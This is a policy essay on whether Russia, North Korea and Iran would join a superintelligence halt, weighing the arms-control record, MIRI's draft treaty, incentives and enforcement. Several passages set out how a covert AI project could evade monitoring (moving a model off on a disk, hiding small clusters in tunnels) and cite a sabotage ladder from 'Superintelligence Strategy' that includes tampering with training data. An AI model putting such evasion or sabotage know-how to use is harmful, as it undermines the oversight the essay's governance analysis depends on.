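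*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Putin's offer had been easy for Russia to make, because it would have kept the limits without bringing back the inspectors, but it would still have continued a restraint that Washington let lapse.

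Russia accepted foreign inspectors at its most sensitive nuclear bases for nine years and mostly kept within the treaty's limits even after the inspections ended. It openly stopped cooperating over a dispute about Ukraine that was unrelated to the treaty's terms. If Russia joined a halt, the coalition could likewise lose its ability to monitor Russian data centres because of an unrelated war or round of sanctions, without any evidence that Russia had started a banned project.

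### North Korea's two exits from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states have nuclear weapons and requires all other members to forgo them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). North Korea joined in December 1985 under pressure from Moscow, which had offered it nuclear power reactors. It was supposed to conclude an inspection agreement within 18 months but took more than six years.

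North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Within months of arriving in 1992, IAEA inspectors used samples from its reprocessing plant to show that it had separated plutonium several times since 1989, so it had probably made more than it admitted. The IAEA asked to see two sites where it suspected that North Korea had hidden waste from the process. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

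The United States and North Korea settled the crisis with the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon, stop building two larger reactors, and eventually dismantle them all. In return, an American-led group would supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two power reactors less suited to making bomb material. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, which held for eight years. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

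During the freeze, however, North Korea was secretly working on the other route to a bomb, enriched uranium, with centrifuges and designs from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American intelligence agencies became convinced of this in 2002. US officials said North Korean diplomats admitted it that October, which North Korea later denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT effective the next day, since all but one day of its notice period had already run in 1993. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

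The Americans had also fallen behind. Builders poured the first concrete for the promised reactors only in August 2002, a year before the target date for finishing them. Defenders of the deal argue that it delayed a plutonium arsenal for eight years at modest cost, while critics say it paid North Korea to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment. Both claims are largely true. A halt could have a similar weakness, because a state could shut down the data centre that inspectors knew about and move its researchers to a secret one.

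### The treaty North Korea refused

North Korea has never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Only three other states are outside it, and one of them, Israel, has signed but not ratified it. South Korea's defence ministry estimates that the North has 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical agents. In 2017 Kim Jong Un's half-brother died after two women smeared VX, a nerve agent, on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport.

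North Korea's refusal to join the Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest refusal in the three countries' records, though it did join the Biological Weapons Convention in 1987. Members of the chemical convention must declare their stocks and destroy them under supervision, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another's territory. The biological convention provides for neither. North Korea may have refused the chemical treaty simply because it valued chemical weapons more than biological ones, but the difference in inspections is probably a large part of the reason. That explanation also fits the timing of its first announced exit from the NPT, which came only after inspectors asked for access.

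The MIRI draft relies on inspections far more than either of these conventions does. Judging by this record, North Korea would be more likely to sign a halt that required only a promise than one that gave foreigners access to its computers.

### Iran inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Iran signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, under the Shah. It began secret work on uranium enrichment in 1985, during its war with Iraq. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two undeclared sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran argued that its agreement with the IAEA did not yet require it to declare Natanz, because the plant contained no nuclear material. But inspectors later found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years, including experiments with uranium it had imported and never reported.

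The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and, when it did not, imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a second enrichment plant that Iran was building inside a mountain near Qom. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003, the year after the exiles' disclosure. Iran may have abandoned that effort because of the exposure, the American invasion of neighbouring Iraq, or both.

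### The 2015 nuclear deal

Under its July 2015 deal with six powers, Iran gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and accepted a limit of 300 kilograms on its stock of enriched uranium. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations, while weapons use about 90%. Inspectors could continuously monitor its main plants and had access to parts of the supply chain, including the workshops that made centrifuge components. In exchange, the other powers lifted most nuclear-related sanctions.

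The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to these limits, with small exceptions such as two brief periods in 2016 when it held slightly more heavy water than agreed. Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for another year or so, then exceeded them step by step from July 2019, announcing most steps in advance.

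By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. By the IAEA's yardstick, that would be enough for 10 weapons if enriched further.

Iran blames the American withdrawal. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, counters that the withdrawal didn't require Iran to build up such a stock, which far exceeded any civilian need. Iran did have other options, including staying within the limits and gaining diplomatic credit for it. But Iran committed no breach of comparable size while the United States was in the deal, and this order of events strongly suggests that the withdrawal was the main cause, though it doesn't explain what Iran did before 2015.

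The withdrawal also does not explain Iran's other dispute with the IAEA, over uranium traces at sites it had never declared. Inspectors had been asking about the traces since 2018, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, because it had not explained them. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

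### Iran's position in late 2026

Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since then. IAEA (2025) reported in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. A second war broke out on 28 February 2026, and access shrank further. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November 2026. Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the 440.9 kilograms survived or where all of it is.

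Iran signed a preliminary deal with the United States in June 2026 and pledged not to build a nuclear weapon. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the pledge would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). Iranian officials said inspections would resume only as part of a final agreement, and no such agreement had followed by December.

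On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China also joined Iran in a statement that the decision had no legal basis, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Either country can veto any new Security Council measure. If the Security Council had to enforce a halt, rather than MIRI's Executive Council, Russia could use its veto to shield Iran.

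Iran has given several reasons for refusing inspectors access. Its ambassador to the IAEA said in September that safe access was physically impossible. On 18 November its mission in Vienna said that attackers could use what inspectors learned to choose targets, and on 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The four Western governments that sponsored the September resolution replied that there was no technical obstacle to the inspectors returning.

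The argument about targets matters most for a halt. The enrichment plants that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025 had been under IAEA inspection, although the Jewish Press editorial calls openness the surest protection against attack. The bombing would give an Iranian official a recent reason to refuse to register every large computing cluster with an American-led body whose members might disable hardware.

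Iran is also debating whether to leave the NPT. Members of parliament have registered ten proposals for withdrawal, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, which relays Al Jazeera. On 31 October Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said it was unclear whether Iran would remain a member after another war. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said the next day that Iran belonged to the treaty and upheld it. Khatiri (2026) reports both remarks in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, written for the Middle East Forum, an American group that strongly opposes Iran's government. Khatiri also quotes an Iranian member of parliament who warned that withdrawal could look like a move towards nuclear weapons and turn other governments against Iran.

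On 23 November the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said members could pass a withdrawal law very quickly once the country's leadership decided on it. Kommersant, which reported this, added that the Kremlin does not want Iran to leave. As of December 2026 Iran remains a member but refuses most of the inspections that membership requires. Threatening to leave may be more useful to Tehran than leaving, because it can use the threat in negotiations for as long as it stays.

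### How often they refused

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they are a poor sample of the three countries' record. A fairer test is to look at treaties open to every state and see which ones the three joined.

| Treaty | United States and China | Russia | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | In | In | Joined, left in 2003 | In |
| Biological Weapons Convention | In | In | In | In |
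| Chemical Weapons Convention | In | In | Never signed | In |
| Anti-personnel mine ban | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Cluster munitions ban | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons | Out | Out | Out | Out |

The three countries joined the first three treaties, which the strongest military powers also accepted, in eight cases out of nine. They joined none of the last three, which those powers stayed out of, and few people noticed. The pattern of joining and then cheating or leaving therefore applies only to the first group.

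A halt led by Washington and Beijing would resemble the first group, because its founders would be the governments whose membership seems to have mattered most, and they would press others to join. But the NPT and the two weapons conventions banned weapons that many governments had already decided they did not need, while Russia, at least, says it needs to keep developing its own large AI models. That difference might discourage the three states from joining.

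Inspectors or the governments themselves later confirmed three secret programmes across the eight memberships: the Soviet biological programme, North Korea's plutonium programme and Iran's enrichment programme. Russia's use of chemical weapons is probably a fourth breach. In September 2017, inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The inspectors had verified the declared stock correctly, but an attack like this needs only a few grams of undeclared agent.

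### How long secrets lasted

Five secret projects give a rough idea of how long a covert cheater can hide. Some of the starting dates are estimates.

| Secret work | Began | Exposed | Years hidden | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, in breach of the convention | 1975 | 1989 | 14 | A defector |
| Iranian enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An exiled opposition group |
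| North Korean plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | 3 | Inspectors' samples |
| North Korean enrichment | About 1998 | 2002 | 4 | Foreign intelligence |
| Russia's 9M729 missile (alleged) | 2008 | 2013 | 5 | American intelligence |

The average is 8.6 years and the median is 5. Treaty inspectors made the first discovery in only one of the five cases. Insiders, exiles and spies made the others, which supports MIRI's plan to rely on whistleblowers and intelligence services as well as inspections. That plan would be hardest to make work in North Korea, where ordinary people can hardly leave or speak freely.

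To compare these delays with the time a secret AI project would need, suppose that the chance of exposure is the same every year and that a project lasts 8.6 years on average before anyone discovers it. The chance that it stays hidden for t years is then

P = exp(−t / 8.6)

A fleet of 1,000 H100s would match Grok 4's training run in about 4.1 years if algorithmic progress is 3× a year, or 8.8 years if it is 1.5×. The chance of staying hidden that long is 62% in the first case and 36% in the second. These percentages are not forecasts, because they rest on only five cases, the table omits undiscovered programmes, and matching Grok 4 would not produce a superintelligence. On these figures, a coalition as slow as the ones that caught these cheaters would be too slow about half the time.

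Exposure also didn't end the projects. North Korea tested a bomb four years after the Americans confronted it over enrichment, and Iran's enrichment programme grew for most of the two decades after the exiles exposed it.

### Inspecting chips compared with inspecting uranium

Some of the evidence that exposed these violations would not exist for AI. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, which is why Iran still faces questions about sites it never declared. Missile tests show up on radar. A training run leaves nothing behind in the building once the operators remove the machines, and they can copy the finished model onto a hard disk and delete the original. The 1,000 H100s in the example above would fill 125 servers, which would fit in one or two trucks.

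Inspections would also be more intrusive in one respect. An inspector can count missiles without learning how they work, but checking what a cluster is computing may require seeing its code and data, which a government may regard as state secrets. New START inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their designs. Engineers would need to invent a similar safeguard for data centres.

Some evidence of a secret AI project would be easier to get, because a project in Russia, North Korea or Iran would depend on imported chips. Inspectors who counted the chips at the factory would at least know how many were missing. By contrast, the Soviet Union needed no foreign supplier to grow anthrax, Russia designed and built the 9M729 missile at home, and Iran learned to make its own centrifuges.

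Large projects would also be detectable by their electricity use. A cluster turns all the power it draws into heat, and satellites may be able to detect the heat from thousands of chips. This would be a weaker clue in Russia than in North Korea, because Russia has many factories that use as much power. As dangerous work comes to require fewer chips, detection would depend less on power use and more on shipping records and insiders willing to talk.

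## Offers and threats that could change their choice

Offering these states incentives to join would probably work better than trying to force them, except where a coalition could cut off their chips. Sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, bombing set Iran's back by about six months, and nobody could safely bomb Russia. Joining a ban would require them to give up less than nuclear disarmament would, because none of the three is known to have a superintelligence project. Fairly small incentives could therefore be enough, though the amount needed would differ from state to state.

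### What a coalition could offer

MIRI suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Russia would gain the most. Russian industry has forecast that it will need 70,000 GPUs by 2030, and that many H100s would cost about $2.2 billion.

The offer would also be dangerous, because MIRI expects members to keep their monitored clusters under domestic control. At half their peak speed, 70,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five and a half months. If Russia then turned inspectors away, as it did under New START, the coalition would have supplied the means to break the ban. Scher and colleagues mention safeguards against members that leave, such as hardware locks that need regular approval from several countries, or placing clusters in third countries, which could confiscate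 them. These are close to what Putin fears when he warns of someone abroad pressing a button. A compromise might be to supply chips with slow links between them, which can run models but are poor at training large ones.

AI services are a weaker incentive. American companies don't offer their chatbots in any of the three countries, so access would be new, but people there with internet access can already download open-weight models that are nearly as good. Iranian firms and universities might still welcome reliable hosted models. North Korea would probably refuse them, since it keeps its people off the global internet.

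Sanctions relief is worth far more but is much harder to deliver. Western governments imposed their sanctions over Ukraine, nuclear weapons and human rights, and lifting them for an AI agreement would weaken those governments' position on all three. The US Congress has also written many of the sanctions into law, so a president alone can't promise to remove them. A narrower offer would exempt only monitored chips and AI services from sanctions.

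Security assurances have a poor reputation. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. North Korean officials have cited the case ever since. Russia broke the assurances it gave Ukraine in 1994. Libya is an imperfect comparison for a superintelligence ban, though, because it gave up a possible deterrent, and a country without a superintelligence project would not be doing so. Assurances matter most to Iran, which has been bombed and has no nuclear weapon.

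Recognition costs little money but could weaken the coalition's control. With a full seat on MIRI's proposed Executive Council, Russia could block an inspection of itself or of Iran. The coalition could instead offer Russia information. Scher and colleagues would have the Technical Body pass everything it collects to Washington and Beijing, which would each run their own verification. Giving Moscow the same right would let Russia check that the Americans had stopped and would recognize it alongside the two leaders, without giving it a veto.

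### Why earlier offers worked or failed

Returning $25 million led to one of the quickest successes with North Korea. In September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons in exchange for energy aid and security assurances. The same month, the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and Macau's authorities froze about $25 million. North Korea boycotted the talks for more than a year and tested its first nuclear bomb. The US arranged the money's return in June 2007, and within weeks North Korea had shut its main reactor and readmitted inspectors. The deal collapsed in late 2008 because the two sides could not agree on how inspectors would check North Korea's declaration of its nuclear activities, including whether they could take samples.

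In Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the United States lifted the main sanctions of the previous three years. Trump thought this was too much relief while North Korea kept other nuclear sites, and the summit ended without an agreement. Hanoi and other negotiations suggest that North Korea responds to relief it can use at once and resists intrusive checks. It might accept less in return for joining an AI agreement, since outsiders know of no large computing cluster it would have to dismantle. But Russia now pays North Korea for weapons and troops, so it would probably demand more for any deal than it did before.

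Iran has reason to doubt American promises. The United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal 28 months after sanctions relief began, while Iran was keeping to its terms. Iranian negotiators would want to know whether a new agreement could survive the next American election. Sanctions relief guaranteed by China would be more credible, because China buys most of Iran's oil.

A smaller arrangement failed more recently. In September 2025 Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspectors would return to Iran's declared sites. Britain, France and Germany then went ahead with restoring the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information, according to the agency's November 2026 report, as published by the Iranian site Tabnak. Negotiators had made progress on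 access while other officials increased the pressure, and Iran treated both as a single policy.

Iran International's *Tasnim says US targeted civilian boats, denies speedboat were hit* reported that later talks in Islamabad stalled because Tehran insisted it had a right to enrich uranium. A halt to superintelligence development might avoid that dispute if its limits also applied to Americans, but Iran would notice that the leaders in AI kept their existing models.

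A coalition could also make offers to individual scientists. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. MIRI similarly proposes funding safer research jobs for AI developers, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire. Russia left the Center in 2015, so a similar programme should not rely on a potential holdout to host it.

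### How the Montreal Protocol drew countries in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a treaty that made staying out unprofitable. Its members agreed to phase out CFCs, ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and aerosols, and to stop trading them with countries outside the treaty. They later extended the trade ban to goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer customers and suppliers.

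Members also created a fund in 1990 to cover developing countries' extra costs, and they gave those countries more time to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Eventually every country joined, including all three potential holdouts: the Soviet Union in 1988, Iran in 1990 and North Korea in 1995.

Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. Other members restricted its exports, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. In the meantime, smugglers moved large amounts of CFCs, much of it from Russia.

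A simple formula shows why this method is harder to use against a state already under sanctions. Let T be the yearly value of the restricted trade to a country, s the share it has already lost to sanctions, k the share of its remaining partners that join the ban, and c the yearly cost of joining. The threat to cut off trade works only if

T(1 − s)k > c

Suppose countries that join the ban cut off trade with those that don't, and a country under no sanctions would lose 40 units from a complete cutoff and 10 from joining. It will join once a quarter of its partners have done so. Russia's recorded imports of AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their pre-war level. If sanctions have already taken 84% of the 40 units, Russia has only 6.4 left to lose, and the threat of a cutoff can't outweigh the 10 it would lose by joining. But official figures miss smuggled goods. If the true loss is 70%, Russia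 has 12 units left to lose, and the threat works once 83% of its remaining suppliers have joined. In practice, that means China has to take part.

Sanctions relief reverses the calculation. If joining also restores the lost trade, Russia gains Ts on top of what it avoids losing. With s at 0.84, that gain is 33.6, more than three times the cost of joining. The values of T and c are invented, but whatever they are, an offer to lift sanctions is stronger than a threat of new ones as long as existing sanctions have already removed most of the trade.

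MIRI proposes two tools for non-parties, an import ban on AI services and chip denial. The import ban would have little effect on Russia, North Korea or Iran, because none of them sells such services abroad on a scale that matters. Chip denial would hurt all three, because they have no factories that could replace the imports. It resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on supplying non-parties, but companies soon had affordable substitutes for CFCs, whereas no substitute exists for advanced AI chips. The lack of a substitute makes denial more effective, but it also makes holdouts more willing to pay smugglers.

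### The MIRI draft's protective actions

If offers and chip denial failed, Article XII of the MIRI draft would let a party act against anyone, inside or outside the agreement, if it had credible evidence that they were trying to build superintelligence or were about to. The table lists the measures in rough order of severity.

| Step | What the coalition would do | Effect on these three states |
|---|---|---|
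| Economic pressure | Trade sanctions, limits on assets, visa bans | Small, unless China joins in |
| UN Security Council | Ask the Council to act | Russia can veto it |
| Cyber operations | Sabotage the project through its computers | Depends on access, which is hardest in North Korea |
| Interdiction or seizure | Stop chip shipments or take the hardware | Practical at sea or in third countries |
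| Military action | Disable or destroy chips and the facilities that serve them | Might lead to war, and with Russia to nuclear war |

In the draft, protective actions start with cyber operations, which come after the first two steps. A party may skip the early steps in an emergency. Otherwise force is a last resort, and it has to be necessary, proportionate and aimed only at the AI project. A party could not use it to change a government or take territory. The party would have to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it would have to stop once the coalition certified that the dangerous work had ended.

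A suspected member would have some protection before that stage. It would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council then called for a short-notice inspection, the member would have to open the site within 24 hours. During that time, inspectors could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it, because 125 servers fit in one or two trucks. A non-party would have none of these procedures, so joining would give a government a chance to clear its name. A state that feared a false accusation might value that chance more than computing time.

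The draft lets any party act on its own judgement, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. Because the Council decides unanimously, the United States could block a finding against an American strike, and China could block one against a Chinese strike. The draft also obliges members not to retaliate against measured protective actions, but the state under attack would often be a non-party and so not bound by this rule.

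Scher and colleagues base the right to act early on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 covers self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many international lawyers would not extend it to a danger that is still years away. Russia, North Korea and Iran would reject the claim. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent, and that written limits make abuse less likely.

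### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal relies on the same threats without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI or losing control of its AI. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

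*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of escalation that starts with spying on a rival's AI developers. The next step is hidden sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often, followed by open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems. Missile strikes on data centres come next, though the paper suggests they are probably unnecessary, and threats against targets unrelated to AI come last. Hidden sabotage is attractive because training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the victim may not be sure that anyone attacked it.

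Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as unrealistic because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and they say treaties fail without the threat of force. The inspections and protective actions in the MIRI draft address part of this criticism. The two proposals differ more in who enforces the limits and for how long. Under the draft, members stop first and act together against those who don't, while under Hendrycks and colleagues' sabotage proposal, each state keeps developing and watches the others, in a standoff that isn't meant to last for decades.

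*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a standoff based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. The United States and China may meet this condition. North Korea has capable hackers but little ability to watch a distant data centre or strike it, while the United States can do both.

Hendrycks and colleagues reserve deterrence for superpowers, whose leaders they expect to weigh risks. They propose denying chips to "rogue actors", a category that includes terrorist groups and "small pariah states". They don't list those states, but North Korea would fit, and probably Iran. Russia fits neither category well, because it has a superpower's weapons but only a minor power's computing capacity. It could damage American data centres and has few of its own to lose, so mutual sabotage would give Moscow more influence than its AI industry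 justifies. A Russian government that wanted to be treated as an equal might prefer this arrangement to a halt.

### Sanctions on North Korea

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after its first nuclear test, and tightened them repeatedly. By late 2017 the sanctions banned most of its exports, including coal and textiles, and capped its oil imports. By South Korean estimates, its exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $0.24 billion in 2018. North Korea kept testing missiles and enlarging its arsenal. It found other income, including what UN investigators estimated was $3 billion from cyber theft between 2017 and 2023.

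In 2009 the UN Security Council set up a panel of eight experts to report on violations of its sanctions on North Korea. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, while thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia had wanted an expiry date on the sanctions themselves. The panel had also been examining North Korean arms shipments to Russia, which gave Moscow a clear motive to end its work. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, later formed a monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate.

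The veto ended the panel but left the sanctions in force, because lifting them would need a new resolution that the United States could veto. The panel was vulnerable because its mandate lapsed unless the Security Council renewed it every year. The inspectorate for a halt should therefore have permanent authority. The MIRI draft has no expiry date, but the Executive Council would set the budget by unanimous vote, so either superpower could block the Technical Body's funding.

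Sanctions failed to change Pyongyang's mind about nuclear weapons, but they did better at keeping technology out, judging by the old graphics cards in North Korean research papers. Keeping technology out matters more for AI, because North Korea could mine its own uranium and learn to enrich it, but it can't make an AI chip like Nvidia's H100. Even leaky sanctions slow down a project that needs thousands of imported parts and replacements every few years.

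### The strikes on Iran

In June 2025, American aircraft dropped fourteen of their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Iran, most of them on the enrichment plant near Qom. The American and Israeli attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the strikes, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a weapon three to six months after deciding to. Afterwards they put it at about nine months to a year, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, so the bombing had added about six months.

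The agencies had not changed their estimate by May 2026, two months after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much larger war. American forces had concentrated on conventional military targets, and some analysts thought few nuclear targets remained that could be destroyed safely. The main obstacle was the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA believes about half of the most highly enriched material was in tunnels at Isfahan, but it can't verify this.

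The attacks also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They now can't locate 8.6 tonnes of less enriched uranium either. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 and that the IAEA has never been inside it. The estimate of nine months to a year is therefore less certain than the one before the strikes.

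Iran complains that inspections help its attackers, and the timing gives the complaint some support. The Business Times noted that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. The State Department has since offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, and Iran replied that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy for the United States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that paying whistleblowers might look like paying citizens to betray their country. The Iranian dispute suggests that rewards can also make a government trust inspectors even less.

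Force did not make Iran more willing to compromise either. In July, US analysts judged that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften its position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026), which relayed The Washington Post. By September, they thought Tehran had a better sense of the limits of American pressure and of its own power to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil supply, Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reported. Six months of war had also drained American military stocks and political support, according to Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026).

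Defenders of the strikes can answer that Iran has not tested a bomb and has lost the plants that would have enriched more uranium. White House officials also say the 2026 war shattered the defence industry that shielded the programme. Both points have some force, but they are evidence that the programme was delayed and Iran weakened, not that the programme has ended.

The partly trained model is an AI project's equivalent of the hidden uranium, because engineers can save it to a disk and carry it away. But after a strike they would need new chips to continue, whereas Iran can build its own centrifuges. How much time the strike gained would depend on how quickly the state could replace its hardware. At the rate Shreya shipped H100s to Russia, a buyer could replace 1,000 of them in 19 days. If the coalition had closed that route, the loss might be permanent. Bombing a data centre therefore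 makes little sense unless the coalition is already keeping new chips out.

### Russia

Russia could answer a strike with nuclear weapons. The nuclear doctrine it revised in November 2024 allows their use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory. A strike on a single data centre would hardly meet that description, and Ukraine has hit Russian refineries and bomber bases without a nuclear response. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia. An American or Chinese strike would be the first of its kind, and no government could be sure how the Kremlin would react.

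The Security Council would not help either, because Russia could veto any resolution against itself. When the council met on Iran in October 2026, Russia and China voted against even the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. They lost 11 to 2 and could not block it, because vetoes don't apply to procedural votes.

Covert sabotage is possible, but Russia could reply in kind. The leading countries have many more data centres to lose, and during a halt their hospitals, banks and armies would still rely on them to run existing models. Chinese control over supply is therefore the strongest form of pressure. Beijing could apply it without a UN resolution or an act of war, simply by refusing Sberbank's order and policing its own resellers.

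### Escalation and the visible data centre

The main objection to all these threats is that they could start the war they are meant to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* adds that hidden sabotage may stop working, because projects could become very hard to hack as AI improves surveillance and computer security. Missiles would then be the only threat left, "resulting in a dangerously unstable situation". Hacking may already be too hard in North Korea. Former American officials told Reuters in 2015 that the United States had tried and failed to sabotage the country's nuclear programme with a computer worm like Stuxnet, which had wrecked Iranian centrifuges. They said the worm could not reach the isolated machines. North Korea also has nuclear weapons, artillery within range of Seoul, and a 2022 law that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks its command system.

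The usual reply is that a data centre is an easier target than an arsenal, so an attack could be smaller and less ambiguous. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers weighing well over 100 tonnes, and their power use and heat are hard to hide. By comparison, Iran's most highly enriched uranium weighs less than half a tonne and gives off no useful signal at a distance. Hendrycks and colleagues add that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and they propose that governments put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Building the largest data centres underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

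This reply is sound for large clusters but weak for small ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs only about 1.4 megawatts and would fit in a modest tunnel, and Iran and North Korea both have long experience of digging tunnels. The costs that Hendrycks and colleagues cite are for the world's largest supercomputers. Visibility would also become less of an advantage as algorithms improved.

Seeing a building from outside also doesn't reveal what the computers inside are doing, and a mistaken attack would kill people for nothing. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, after inspectors had been absent for several years. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting trusted AI systems inspect a rival's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, but they call the idea speculative. Until such a method works, a coalition would need people inside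 the building, and the host government would have to let them in.

### Which tool fits which state

| Tool | Russia | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised computing | Strong, if the chips are in Russia | Weak | Moderate, given its power shortages |
| AI services | Weak, has its own | Weak | Moderate |
| Sanctions relief | Strong, but tied to Ukraine | Strong | Strong, if it can trust the offer |
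| Security assurances | Weak | Moderate, best from China | Strong, if it can trust the offer |
| Recognition or a seat | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Import bans on AI services | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Chip denial | Strong, if China takes part | Strong | Strong |
| Cyber sabotage | Possible, with retaliation likely | Difficult | Possible |
| Seizure or strikes | Only shipments abroad | Only shipments abroad | Possible, for a short delay |

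These ratings are judgements based on the cases above, and the one for Iranian computing is the least certain because little is known about Iran's industry. The most promising package for Russia combines monitored chips with access to inspection data, backed by a Chinese refusal to sell outside the agreement. Iran would need sanctions relief that arrives early and that Washington can't easily cancel. A modest payment might get North Korea's signature, but past negotiations suggest that inspection rights would cost much more.

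The coalition would also have to offer Russia monitored chips while Russia is still short of chips. If Huawei fills Sberbank's order first, the coalition would lose both its best offer and its best threat.

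## Whether a halt needs their signature

A halt could require Russia, North Korea and Iran to join, to admit inspectors, or only to remain unable to build a superintelligence. States have met each of these requirements without meeting the others, though diplomats often treat them as a package.

| What the state gives | What the coalition gains | A state that gave only this |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A legal promise not to build or help others build | North Korea, which spent six years in the NPT before it admitted inspectors |
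| Inspection | Evidence about the sites inspectors can reach | India, which never joined the NPT but admits inspectors to many civilian reactors |
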